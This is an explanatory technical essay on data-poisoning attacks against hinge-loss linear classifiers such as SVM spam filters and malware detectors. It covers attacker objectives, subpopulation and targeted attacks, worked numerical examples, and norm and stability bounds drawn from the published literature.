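# Data-poisoning attacks on hinge-loss linear classifiers: what the attacker maximises, and what the model leaves out

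## What is a poisoning attack on a linear classifier?

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds chosen samples to a machine-learning system's training data, without altering its software, so that it learns a worse model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* extended the idea to the support vector machine, a standard method for training linear classifiers, which have been a common test case since.

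### Features, weights and a spam filter

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, in this case two. Apache SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, does this by adding up scores. It checks each message against a list of rules, such as whether the subject line contains "!!!", and each rule has a score. If the scores of the matching rules reach a threshold (5.0 by default), the message counts as spam. The project's guide for administrators, *Adjusting Rule Scores*, describes a spam message that matched six rules. The "!!!" rule contributed 0.65, a rule about HTML-only messages 0.32, and the other four about 0.3 between them. The total of 1.3 was well below that system's threshold of 9.0, so the message went through.

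This is a linear classifier. A list of numbers x, called features, describes each input. For SpamAssassin, a feature is 1 if the rule matches and 0 if it does not. The classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a list θ, and computes the weighted sum ⟨θ, x⟩ = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …. It predicts the label sign(⟨θ, x⟩), which is +1 (spam) when the sum is positive and −1 (legitimate) when it is negative. A threshold of 5 fits the same formula if every message has an extra feature that always equals 1 and has a weight of −5. The inputs whose weighted sum is exactly zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface with one class on each side.

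People could set the weights by hand, but usually a program learns them from examples. *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) describes a program that fits the scores to a collection of sorted mail in about 15 seconds, where the older method needed several hours. Volunteers contribute spam and anonymised legitimate mail to the SpamAssassin project, which processes it automatically to help produce updated rules. Anyone who can get mail into such a collection has some influence over the resulting filter, which a poisoner can exploit.

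### Hinge loss and the training problem

To choose weights, a learner needs a measure of how badly a given θ does on a given sample. Counting mistakes gives the error rate, or 0-1 loss, which is what people usually care about in the end. It is awkward to minimise, though. A small change to the weights mostly leaves the count where it was and then, at some point, makes it jump. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss instead:

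hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

Here y is the true label, so y⟨θ, x⟩ is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. For example, suppose a toy filter has weights of +1.5 for the word "free", +1 for "!!!", −2 for "meeting" and −0.5 for the constant feature, and it receives three messages that are all spam (y = +1).

| The message contains | Weighted sum | Hinge loss | Prediction |
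|---|---|---|---|
| "free" and "!!!" | 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 2 | max(0, 1 − 2) = 0 | right, with room to spare |
| "!!!" only | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | max(0, 1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | right, but by less than 1 |
| "free" and "meeting" | 1.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1 | max(0, 1 + 1) = 2 | wrong |

The 0-1 losses of the same three messages are 0, 0 and 1. A wrong prediction always has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. The average can be far above the error rate because hinge loss has no upper limit. For example, a spam message with a weighted sum of −50 has a hinge loss of 51.

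The support vector machine picks the θ that minimises the average hinge loss over its N training samples plus a penalty on large weights. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write the problem in this form:

minimise over θ: (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)

‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and the regularisation strength λ sets how much the penalty counts. Many programs use a constant C instead and minimise ½‖θ‖² plus C times the total loss. Dividing the formula above by λ shows that this is the same problem with C = 1/(λN), so a large C means weak regularisation.

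The problem is convex, meaning that the objective is bowl-shaped and has no false bottoms for a solver to get stuck in. For a fixed sample, the hinge loss is the larger of two functions of θ, one constant at zero and the other a straight slope. The larger of two such functions is always convex, and so is an average of many of them. The penalty then guarantees a single solution. Suppose two different weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂ both reached the minimum. Halfway between them, the average hinge loss is no higher than the mean of its two values, while the penalty is lower than the mean of its two values by (λ/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². The halfway point would then beat the minimum, which is impossible. Without the penalty the argument fails, and so does the conclusion: if some θ gives every sample a hinge loss of zero, 2θ and 3θ do too. (Some authors keep the constant term outside the penalty. The other weights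 are still unique in that case, but the constant need not be.)

The training set and λ determine the classifier, so an attacker who knows both can work out in advance what the learner will produce. This takes little computation. In *Pegasos*, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues give a solver that adjusts the weights using one training example at a time, and they prove that the number of steps it needs grows only in proportion to 1/λ and, up to logarithmic factors, to the inverse of the accuracy wanted. An attacker can therefore retrain the victim's classifier many times with different poison before using any of it.

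### The game in three moves

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, divide attacks on learning systems by whether they influence the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained classifier gets wrong. Poisoning is a causative attack, which changes what the classifier learns. In one of their examples, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages contain the same words, so a filter that only records which words occur cannot tell them apart. If it trains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the spam through. Another attacker might pad spam with ordinary words so that the filter starts blocking legitimate mail.

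Most later work on linear classifiers uses a stripped-down version of the causative game. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give it three moves:

1. Chance draws n clean samples from some distribution.
2. The attacker, having seen them, adds εn poisoned points.
3. The learner trains on everything and produces a classifier θ̂.

The attacker wants θ̂ to perform badly and the learner wants it to perform well. Steinhardt and colleagues measure its performance on the distribution that the clean samples came from. In the original game of Barreno and colleagues, the attacker also chose the distribution of inputs that the finished classifier would face. The three-move version leaves out that choice.

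The number ε is the attacker's budget, the ratio of poisoned points to clean ones. Other authors, particularly in learning theory, prefer the corruption rate η, the poisoned share of the whole training set. With n clean points and εn poisoned ones the conversion is

η = εn / (n + εn) = ε/(1 + ε), and in the other direction ε = η/(1 − η).

The attacker's budget ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean points, while η is the poisoned fraction of the whole training set. Adding 30 poisoned points to 1,000 clean ones gives ε = 3% and η = 2.9%, a negligible difference. Adding 300 gives 30% and 23%, and adding 1,000 gives 100% and 50%. "30% poisoned data" can therefore mean two rather different attacks on the same 1,000 clean points, one with 300 poisoned points and the other with about 429.

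The corruption rate also shows what the attacker has bought. On the combined data, the learner minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1 − η) × (average hinge loss on the clean data) + η × (average hinge loss on the poisoned points).

The attacker controls only the last term. If η is small, the poisoned points carry little weight, so they need high leverage to compensate.

### Adding, replacing and relabelling

The attacker is assumed to add points but not change existing ones. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this by noting that systems constantly take in new data, such as product reviews or insurance claims, whereas changing records already in a database would require breaking into it. Biggio and colleagues make the same point about malware detectors, because anyone can add samples to the web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines set up to attract attacks) from which developers gather their data.

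Replacing points gives the attacker more power. An attacker who swaps 30 of 1,000 samples for their own leaves the learner with 970 clean ones, so η is exactly 3%. If the attacker can choose which samples to replace, they can remove the clean ones that determine where the decision boundary lies. Learning theorists study a version of replacement called malicious noise.

Label flipping is a restricted kind of replacement in which the features stay the same and only y changes sign. It takes little skill, but NIST warns that degrading a whole model this way may take a large percentage of poisoned samples. Changing a single prediction can take far fewer. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how few labels would have to be flipped to change one prediction, such as a lender's model's decision on the attacker's own loan application.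 In a dataset of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that could be classified as a 4 after flipping two of the thousands of training labels. Their count is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and also gives the attacker's answer on the target. The learner might still choose a different classifier, so this many flips makes the attack possible but doesn't guarantee it. Computing the count exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large dataset, and Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds instead.

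In the three-move game, the attacker usually sets both the features and the label of each added point. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation of their attack. A spam filter takes its labels from its users, so a spammer can send any message but cannot make the recipients mark it as legitimate. NIST uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks that don't require control of the labels. In its malware example, an attacker can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside process determines the file's label.

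### What the attacker knows

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows a lot. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker see the clean training data and the learner's whole algorithm, including the loss function. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set. In their example, the attacker wants a fake-news detector to pass every page from a certain website. It is natural to assume that this attacker knows the test set, because they chose it, and that the defender does not.

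The justification for assuming a well-informed attacker comes from computer security, where relying on secrecy is poor practice. Steinhardt and colleagues trace this principle to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. Barreno and colleagues would rather overestimate an attacker than underestimate one. Biggio and colleagues concede that knowledge of the training data is "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but suggest that a real attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source. NIST calls attacks with full knowledge white-box, those with little or no knowledge black-box, and those in between gray-box. The attack that Gupta and colleagues study is near black-box, since their attacker knows only that the victim's classifier is linear.

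Assuming that the attacker knows everything matters more for attacks than for guarantees. A guarantee proved against such an attacker also holds against anyone who knows less. An attack that succeeds with full knowledge shows that the damage is possible, but not whether an outsider could cause it.

### Why linear models still get attention

Linear classifiers are smaller and older than current neural networks, but they are still in use. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, note that SageMaker, Amazon's service for training models, offers linear models for tabular data (rows and columns). For images, SageMaker trains a linear layer on top of a pretrained feature extractor. A large network, trained earlier on other data, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the customer's own data determine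 only the final weighted sum. If that last step uses hinge loss, everything above applies to it, with the network's output as x.

Malware detection is the other common example. Drebin, a 2014 detector for Android apps, is a linear support vector machine whose features include the permissions an app requests and the sensitive system functions it calls. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for instance in *DRMD* (2025) and *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), but that does not prove that anyone relies on it to protect phones. Poisoning research also continues to study linear models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) starts with a linear classifier trained on regularised hinge loss, then moves to networks, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes a linear support vector machine among the three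 models it attacks. Linear models appeal to researchers partly because a training problem with one solution allows exact statements about what an attacker can force. Suya and colleagues limited their study to linear models because, even after years of experiments, attacks on them were "still not well understood".

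## What does the attacker try to maximise, and on whose data?

In the three-move game, the attacker wants the trained classifier θ̂ to perform badly. Before anyone can compute an attack, "badly" needs a measure and a set of inputs to apply it to. The distribution of those inputs and their labels is the target distribution, T. If the measure is hinge loss, the attacker's problem is

maximise over the poisoned points: the average of max(0, 1 − y⟨θ̂, x⟩) over (x, y) from T

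where θ̂ is the classifier that minimises the learner's own objective, (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus the average hinge loss on the clean and poisoned data together.

The attacker can insert at most εn points, all of which must come from a feasible set containing every point that the data format and any filter allow.

The attacker's optimisation problem contains the learner's. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, wrote down a general version, with the attacker's problem as the upper level and the learner's as the lower level. The learner trains on each candidate set of poisoned points, and the attacker scores the set by the resulting classifier. The poisoned points' own losses don't count towards that score, because the points appear only in the lower level. T appears only in the upper level, so the learner trains the same way whatever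 the attacker's goal. Problems with this structure are NP-hard in general, and practical attacks use approximations.

An attacker can score an attack without using T. In one of Mei and Zhu's demonstrations, the attacker alters the measurements of 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine will treat alcohol as the main sign of quality. In another, the attacker wants a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Both attackers choose target weights and score an attack by how far the learned weights are from them. That makes sense if the attacker cares about the weights themselves, for example because someone will read them as evidence about wine. An attacker who cares about predictions has to decide whose data to evaluate them on.

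### Five choices of T

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi et al., 2020) classifies attacks by the distribution on which the attacker wants accuracy to fall and the distribution on which the attacker wants it unchanged. The table follows this scheme and adds a row for attackers who work from a sample.

| T | Usual name | What the attacker wants to leave intact |
|---|---|---|
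| The clean distribution | Indiscriminate or availability attack | Nothing |
| A sample from the clean distribution | The same attack, as people compute it | Nothing |
| A defined part of the clean distribution | Subpopulation attack | Predictions for everyone else |
| One test point, or a few | Targeted attack | All other predictions |
| Clean inputs with a trigger added | Backdoor attack | Predictions on inputs without the trigger |

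The two-level problem above has no term for the right-hand column. An attacker who needs to stay unnoticed has to add a penalty term for it or choose a T that they can damage without affecting much else.

Most research on linear classifiers uses the first row. The game is then zero-sum, since any increase in test loss helps the attacker and hurts the learner equally. Steinhardt and colleagues compare this attack to denial of service, and study it because it compromises the model broadly. Koh and colleagues also use it in all their experiments, although they say that most of their methods work for other test sets. In Suya and colleagues' work on which distributions resist poisoning, the attacker maximises the classifier's risk on the clean distribution while the learner minimises hinge loss, so the two objectives don't need to use the same measure. An obvious objection to this choice of T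 is that few attackers would want it, because a spam filter that starts failing on everything will attract attention, and a spammer gains nothing from its mistakes on other people's mail.

Nobody has the clean distribution, so the attacker needs a substitute. In Biggio and colleagues' attack, the attacker draws a validation sample and looks for the one poisoned point that maximises the total hinge loss on it. In their experiment on artificial data, the validation sample had 500 points per class and the training set only 25. A simulation can easily generate that many points, but an outsider would rarely have twenty times as much data as the victim. With a smaller sample, some of the damage may fail to carry over to new inputs. Koh and colleagues avoid the estimate by letting the attacker see the test set, but T is then strictly that test set. One of their datasets, Dogfish (pictures of dogs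 and fish), has 600 test images with 2,048 features each, which gives the attacker plenty of room to exploit quirks of those images.

T can also be a single input, such as the loan applicant in Gupta and colleagues. Changing the prediction for even one input can take many label flips. Across 15 datasets, their average upper bound on the number of flips needed ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to 31% for a set of loan records. When they flipped those labels and retrained, the new classifier gave the attacker's answer 93% of the time on the loan data but only 17% of the time on the digits, so a reliable attack on the digits would need more flips.

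In a backdoor attack, T consists of ordinary inputs to which the attacker adds a pattern once the model is in use, so this attacker needs access to those inputs as well as to the training data.

### Attacking one group

A subpopulation attack is narrower than an indiscriminate attack but broader than an attack on a single point. The attacker picks a group, such as users of a certain age, and tries to make the model misclassify its members, including those the attacker has no data on.

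Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who knows much less than those in the three-move game. This attacker can't see the training data or change the inputs that the finished model receives, but has a separate dataset from the same distribution and enough computing power to train a model like the victim's. The attack has three steps.

1. Divide the population into groups. One method, FeatureMatch, uses annotations such as race and age band. The other, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a model on their own data, takes the numbers it computes internally for each input, and lets a clustering program sort the inputs into, say, 100 clusters.
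2. Choose a group to attack.
3. Take members of that group from the attacker's own data, give them the wrong label and add them to the training set.

The attack size α is the number of poisoned points per group member in the training data, so at α = 1 there are as many wrongly labelled members as genuine ones. Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage, which is the rise in error rate on new test points from the group, and collateral damage, which is the rise on test points outside the group.

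Their models are neural networks trained on a loss other than the hinge loss. The closest to a linear classifier predicts gender from face photographs, using features from a pretrained network and training only the last layer. With ClusterMatch at α = 2, error rates rose by an average of 33.5 percentage points in the five worst-hit clusters, and by 55.6 points in the worst. FeatureMatch had a smaller effect, averaging 19.2 points across five groups. At α = 1, collateral damage averaged only 0.3 points.

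Training the whole network made the attack stronger. On the face images, 29 poisoned points among 7,000 training images raised one cluster's error rate by 50 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one cluster's error rate rose by 74 percentage points. The paper lists 126 poisoned points for CIFAR-10 in one place and implies about 144 in another, but both figures are under 0.6% of the 25,000 training images. According to the paper, earlier indiscriminate and backdoor attacks needed control of roughly 10% or 20% of the data.

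These are the worst results out of about 100 clusters, so they suit an attacker who is content to harm any group and can pick the easiest, but are too high for one with a particular group in mind, who is closer to the FeatureMatch case. In census data, for instance, the model's accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7% at α = 2. Some attacks did very little. On film reviews, with a mostly frozen language model, even the worst-hit cluster among those tested lost less than 5 points at α = 1.

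Defences built for indiscriminate attacks gave uneven protection. TRIM repeatedly discards the training points with the highest loss. On the face data at α = 2, it eliminated the 48 points of damage to one cluster but left 26 points of damage to another, slightly more than with no defence. A few dozen mislabelled faces hardly change the average loss, which is what such a defence is designed to protect.

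### Why hinge loss stands in for the error rate

All these attackers ultimately want wrong predictions. Koh and colleagues first define the attacker's goal as maximising the error rate on the test set, then replace the error rate with hinge loss, which is "continuous and easier to optimize". The error rate is hard to optimise, for the attacker as for the learner, because a small move of a poisoned point usually leaves it unchanged and so doesn't show where to move the point next. Hinge loss is piecewise linear in θ. Every target point with y⟨θ, x⟩ below 1 contributes a slope of −yx, and the sum of these slopes is a direction in which to push the weights to increase the loss. Points above 1 contribute nothing, so Biggio and colleagues compute their gradient only from validation points with a positive loss.

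They also checked the substitution on their artificial data. They tried the poisoned point at every position on a grid, retrained each time, and plotted the hinge loss and the error rate. The two plots looked alike, so they concluded that hinge loss approximates the error rate well. But the test used only one poisoned point, two features and two round clouds of data.

Hinge loss is also an upper bound on the error rate, as the last section showed. A defender who can guarantee a hinge loss below 0.05 has therefore also guaranteed an error rate below 5%. The bound doesn't help the attacker, because a high hinge loss doesn't guarantee any errors. The attacker has a weaker guarantee if the weighted sums ⟨θ̂, x⟩ on T all lie between −B and B. A correctly classified point then has a hinge loss of at most 1, and a misclassified one at most 1 + B. If the average hinge loss is h, the error rate must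 therefore be at least (h − 1)/B, which is above zero only when h is greater than 1.

### Example A: more loss, no errors

Suppose inputs have a single feature, with no constant term, and λ = 0.1. Every clean point has yx = 0.5, so a positive weight classifies it correctly. Every poisoned point has yx = −1, which pulls the other way and is twice as far from zero. The learner picks the weight w that minimises

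0.05w² + (1 − η) max(0, 1 − 0.5w) + η max(0, 1 + w).

Without poison, the learner picks w = 2, the smallest weight at which the clean points have no loss. Between w = −1 and w = 2, the slope of the objective is 0.1w − 0.5(1 − η) + η, which is zero at w = 5 − 15η. As long as 5 − 15η is above 2, the learner stays at w = 2, because a larger weight would only increase the penalty and the loss on the poison.

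| Corruption rate η | Weight w | Hinge loss on clean data | Error rate on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 35% | −0.25 | 1.125 | 100% |
| 40% | −1 | 1.5 | 100% |

Up to η = 20%, the attack has no effect by either measure. Between 20% and 33%, the hinge loss climbs steadily while the classifier still gets every clean point right. At η = 1/3 the weight passes through zero, and beyond that the classifier gets every clean point wrong. An attacker with η = 25% could therefore report a large increase in loss, even though no user of the classifier would notice any difference.

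### Example B: more errors, hardly any more loss

This example adds a second feature to Example A. A small group makes up q = 4% of the training set, and its members have yx = 0.5 on the second feature and zero on the first. The majority is as in Example A, with zero on the second feature. The attacker inserts points with yx = −1 on the second feature and zero on the first.

The weight v on the second feature depends only on the group and the poison. Setting the slope to zero as before gives

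v = 10(q/2 − η) = 0.2 − 10η.

Without poison, v is 0.2. The classifier gets the group right, but with a hinge loss of 0.90, because the group has too few points to outweigh the penalty on a larger weight. v changes sign at η = q/2 = 2%. At η = 3%, v is −0.1, and the group's hinge loss has risen by only 0.15, to 1.05, but its error rate has gone from 0 to 100%. The majority's weight is still 2 and its predictions are unchanged. Averaged over all the clean data, hinge loss has risen from 0.036 to about 0.043, which would be easy to miss.

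The break-even point depends on how far out the poison lies. If the attacker used copies of group members with the wrong label, as Jagielski and colleagues do, the poison would have yx = −0.5 and the sign would change at η = q, or α = 1. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove a related result for learners that decide on each group from that group's data alone. Such a learner predicts the group's more common label, so an attacker can change its prediction by flipping more than half of the group's labels. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version for added points, in which the data come from k separate groups and some attack with at most n/k points changes what such a learner returns more often than not. Real models don't treat groups this separately, and even at α = 2, no group in Jagielski and colleagues' experiments fell to 0% accuracy.

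The two examples together show that the choice of measure can also change which attack looks best. Suppose T is the whole clean distribution, 25% of the training set is poison, the group still makes up 4%, and each poisoned point can use only one of the two features. If the attacker puts all the poison on the first feature, average hinge loss on the clean data rises to about 0.50, but there are no errors. When all the poison is on the second feature, average hinge loss is only 0.08, but the classifier gets the whole group wrong, which is about 5% of the clean data. An attacker maximising hinge loss would therefore choose the first attack, even though only the second causes errors.

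This conflict can't arise if T is a single point. The point is misclassified once its hinge loss exceeds 1, so maximising its loss also causes an error whenever the attacker can cause one. The conflict comes from averaging over points whose losses the attacker can raise by different amounts.

### What T does to the price of an attack

The attacker must control a third of the training set to do any damage in Example A, but only 2% in Example B, even though the learner and the length of the poisoned points are the same. Both attacks need one poisoned point for every two clean points in T, and T is much smaller in Example B. A claim that a classifier withstands 3% poisoning therefore means little unless we know which T it refers to.

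Example B is the easiest case for the attacker, because the group has a feature to itself. Most groups share features with their neighbours, whose data make the attack harder. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured this effect on linear classifiers trained with hinge loss. They recorded the smallest number of poisoned points, relative to the clean data, with which they could make the classifier get half of a group wrong. In one artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, this ratio ranged from just over 5% for one group to just under 36% for another. A group's size did not predict the ratio by itself, because the group's position relative to the rest of the data mattered more.

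The attacker's algorithm can make less difference than that. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) compares its attack with an earlier one by Koh and colleagues. Both attacks start from a target model, a classifier the attacker picks in advance and tries to make the learner produce. For indiscriminate attacks on support vector machines, the two performed about equally. With 5,458 poisoned points, both reduced accuracy at telling handwritten 1s from 7s to 90.2%. With 89 poisoned points on the Dogfish dataset, they reduced accuracy to 82.3% and 82.0%.

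When T was a group, the gap between the older and newer attacks was sometimes very wide. In the same paper's attacks on clusters of low earners in census data, the older attack left accuracy on one cluster at 94.9%, while the newer one cut it to 24.3%, each using about 430 poisoned points. The choice of target model can matter just as much. To get half of a certain group misclassified, Rose and colleagues needed 87 poisoned points with one target model and 647 with a worse one. This is more than a sevenfold difference with the same T, about as large as the difference between the groups that needed the fewest and the most poisoned points.

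So T matters more than the algorithm only if the algorithm is reasonably good. A poor attack can waste any number of poisoning points, but even the best attack needs some minimum number to produce a given classifier. For another of the census clusters, the newer attack used 1,866 points, and Suya and colleagues proved that no attack could produce the same classifier with fewer than about 1,667. For the mildest of their attacks on the 1s and 7s, the figures were 1,737 and 874, so a better attack could at most halve the number of points. Each of these limits applies to one particular classifier, and a different classifier that makes the same mistakes might take fewer points to produce.

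## Why must the attacker's features be bounded?

In Example A every poisoned point had yx = −1, and the attacker needed a third of the training set to flip the classifier. Suppose instead that the attacker controls one point in 1,000 but can put it anywhere, and chooses yx = −1,000. The clean points still have yx = 0.5 and λ is still 0.1, so the learner minimises

0.05w² + 0.999 max(0, 1 − 0.5w) + 0.001 max(0, 1 + 1,000w).

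Each point pulls on the weight in proportion to its distance from zero. The 999 clean points together pull it upwards with a strength of 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.5, and the poisoned point pulls it downwards with a strength of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. The downward pull is stronger, so the learner settles at w = −0.001 and gets every clean point wrong.

### What one distant point can do

The same trick works with many features. Suppose the classifier has no constant term, and pick any decision boundary. Very small weights can produce it, and at those weights every clean point has a hinge loss close to 1 and contributes a gradient as long as its feature vector. The attacker adds up these gradients and places one point far enough away, in the right direction, to cancel them and the small gradient of the penalty. The small weights then minimise the learner's objective. Steinhardt and colleagues conclude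 that a defender who trains on all the data without filtering is "doomed to failure".

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) studies a related but benign problem, in which a teacher knows which classifier a learner should end up with and builds the whole training set to produce it. If the teacher can use any features, one example is enough to give a support vector machine any decision boundary, or two if the classifier has an unpenalised constant term. A poisoner also has to overcome the clean data, but can do so by placing the same number of points farther away.

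Distant poison raises the hinge loss much less. In the example above, the clean points' hinge loss rises only to 1.0005, because the poisoned point already has zero loss at w = −0.001 and moving w further would not reduce it. In general, the learner could always choose zero weights, which give every point a loss of exactly 1, so the trained classifier's average loss over the whole training set is at most 1. Even if all of that loss falls on the clean points, their average is at most 1/(1 − η), which equals 1 + ε. An attacker with a 3% budget therefore cannot push the average hinge loss on the clean training data above 1.03, however far away the poison is.

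*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) derives which weights an attacker with unbounded features can reach. If the learner minimises squared error, any weights are reachable with any budget above zero. With hinge loss, some weights require a minimum budget. For a learner without a penalty, that minimum depends on G, the rate at which the clean hinge loss grows as all the weights are scaled up together. If G is negative, any budget above zero is enough. Otherwise the budget ε must be at least G. Weights that misclassify most clean points by a wide margin have a large G, but scaling them down far enough brings G near zero without changing the predictions. In Example A, which has a penalty, reaching w = −1 takes a corruption rate of 40% at any distance, because at w = −1 every poisoned point beyond distance 1 already has zero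 loss.

With unbounded features, a single poisoned point can cause a 100% error rate, even though the hinge loss on the clean data stays bounded. Knowing the maximum number of poisoned points then gives us almost no information about how safe the predictions are.

### What a norm bound gives the defender

The usual remedy is to require ‖x‖ ≤ R for every training point, clean or poisoned. Two facts follow from this bound, and a third holds even without it.

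For fixed weights θ, the point with the highest hinge loss is the one with the lowest y⟨θ, x⟩. Among vectors of length at most R, that is the one pointing directly against the weights:

x = −yRθ/‖θ‖, with hinge loss 1 + R‖θ‖.

The label makes no difference here, since the attacker can flip y and x together.

Each point's influence is also limited, because the gradient of its hinge loss has length at most R. This gradient is −yx or zero, except at the kink, where the subgradient can be any vector between the two.

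The trained weights themselves can't be very long. Zero weights cost the learner exactly 1, so the penalty (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² on the trained weights is at most 1, and

‖θ̂‖ ≤ √(2/λ).

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) uses this comparison with zero weights, and *Accuracy First* (2017) applies it to logistic loss, where the 2 becomes 2 log 2. Hinge loss allows a slightly better bound on ‖θ̂‖, 1/√λ. At the minimum, λθ̂ equals the average of the training points' negative hinge-loss subgradients, and a point's subgradient can be nonzero only when y⟨θ̂, x⟩ is at most 1. Taking the inner product with θ̂ then shows that λ‖θ̂‖² is at most 1.

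Together, these facts limit the hinge loss on any target distribution inside the ball to 1 + R√(2/λ), whatever the attacker does. This guarantee is weak because it does not improve when the attacker poisons fewer points.

### How far a share η of poison can move the weights

A bound that shrinks with η needs a different argument. Let F be the learner's objective on the clean data and F′ its objective on the poisoned data. Let θ and θ′ be their respective minimisers, and d the distance between them.

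1. Because of the penalty, each objective at distance d from its minimum is at least (λ/2)d² above it. So F(θ′) − F(θ) ≥ (λ/2)d² and F′(θ) − F′(θ′) ≥ (λ/2)d². Adding the two gives λd² ≤ [F(θ′) − F′(θ′)] − [F(θ) − F′(θ)].
2. If the attacker replaces points, F − F′ is η times the average loss on the removed points minus the average loss on the inserted ones. If the attacker adds points, it is η times the average loss on the clean points minus the average loss on the poison. No slope is longer than R, so each average changes by at most Rd between θ and θ′. The right-hand side in step 1 is therefore at most 2ηRd.
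3. Dividing by λd gives

‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2ηR/λ.

On a target point of length at most R, moving the weights by this much changes the hinge loss by at most R times as much. The average hinge loss on any target distribution within the ball therefore rises by at most

2ηR²/λ.

The bound requires no other assumption about the target distribution, so it applies to a single user as well as to the whole population. But the penalty must apply to every weight, including the constant term's. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their version of the bound could allow an unpenalised constant term.

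Their version concerns removing one training point, and they used it to show that a classifier's training loss predicts its loss on new data. Privacy researchers adopted the idea because the amount of noise needed to hide one person's record depends on how much that record can change the model. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that replacing one of n points in the unit ball moves the weights by at most 2/(nλ), which is the bound above with η = 1/n and R = 1. They needed a smooth loss, so they replaced the hinge loss with a rounded version. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, covered the hinge loss itself, with a constant twice as large. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) gives the general form, which replaces R with any limit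 on the loss's slope and λ with the objective's minimum curvature.

For poisoning, however, the bound grows with the number of points the attacker controls. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) similarly reports that learners that add noise for privacy resist an attacker who can poison only a few items, but are vulnerable to one who can poison enough of them.

### How loose the bound is

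In Example A, with R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the stability bound allows the clean hinge loss to rise by 20η. At η = 20% this is 4, but the true rise is zero. For any η above about 5%, the comparison with zero weights gives a better bound on the clean data. The stability bound also limits the change in a clean point's weighted sum to 0.5 × 20η. The sum starts at 1, so the clean predictions are guaranteed to stay correct up to η = 10%, although they actually stay correct until 33%.

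The gap can be far larger on real data. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Koh and colleagues use 784-pixel images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.01. An all-white image has length √784 = 28, so with a 3% budget the stability bound allows the hinge loss to rise by about 4,600, although the comparison with zero weights caps the loss on the clean training data at 1.03. Rescaling the pixels doesn't help, because the stability bound depends on R and λ only through the ratio R²/λ. If every feature is divided by 28, the same classifier needs weights 28 times as large, and λ has to fall by a factor of 784 to keep the penalty the same.

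No formula in η, R and λ alone can improve on this bound, though, because it is exact for some learners. Suppose λ = 2, clean points have yx = 1 and poisoned points have yx = −1. The penalty is so strong that every point stays inside the margin and contributes its full gradient. The weight is (1 − 2η)/2, and the clean hinge loss rises by exactly η, as the bound allows. Example B comes close because the small group's points are also all inside the margin. At η = 3%, the weight on the group's feature moves by 0.3, half of the 0.6 that the bound permits. Example A's majority is much safer because its points can offset some poison before the weights change.

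A large λ would be a bad choice here, although the formula makes it look like a good one. The table shows Example A at η = 25% with three values of λ. The clean hinge loss before the attack is zero in each case.

| λ | Largest rise in clean hinge loss under the bound | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

As λ grows, the bound improves but the attack does more damage. With weak regularisation, the weight stays at w = 2 until the poison almost outweighs the clean data. A stronger penalty already pulls the weight towards zero, so it takes less poison to start moving it. Koh and colleagues also warn that more regularisation can make a learner more susceptible to attack, because the learner becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points along with the clean data.

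### When the predictions flip
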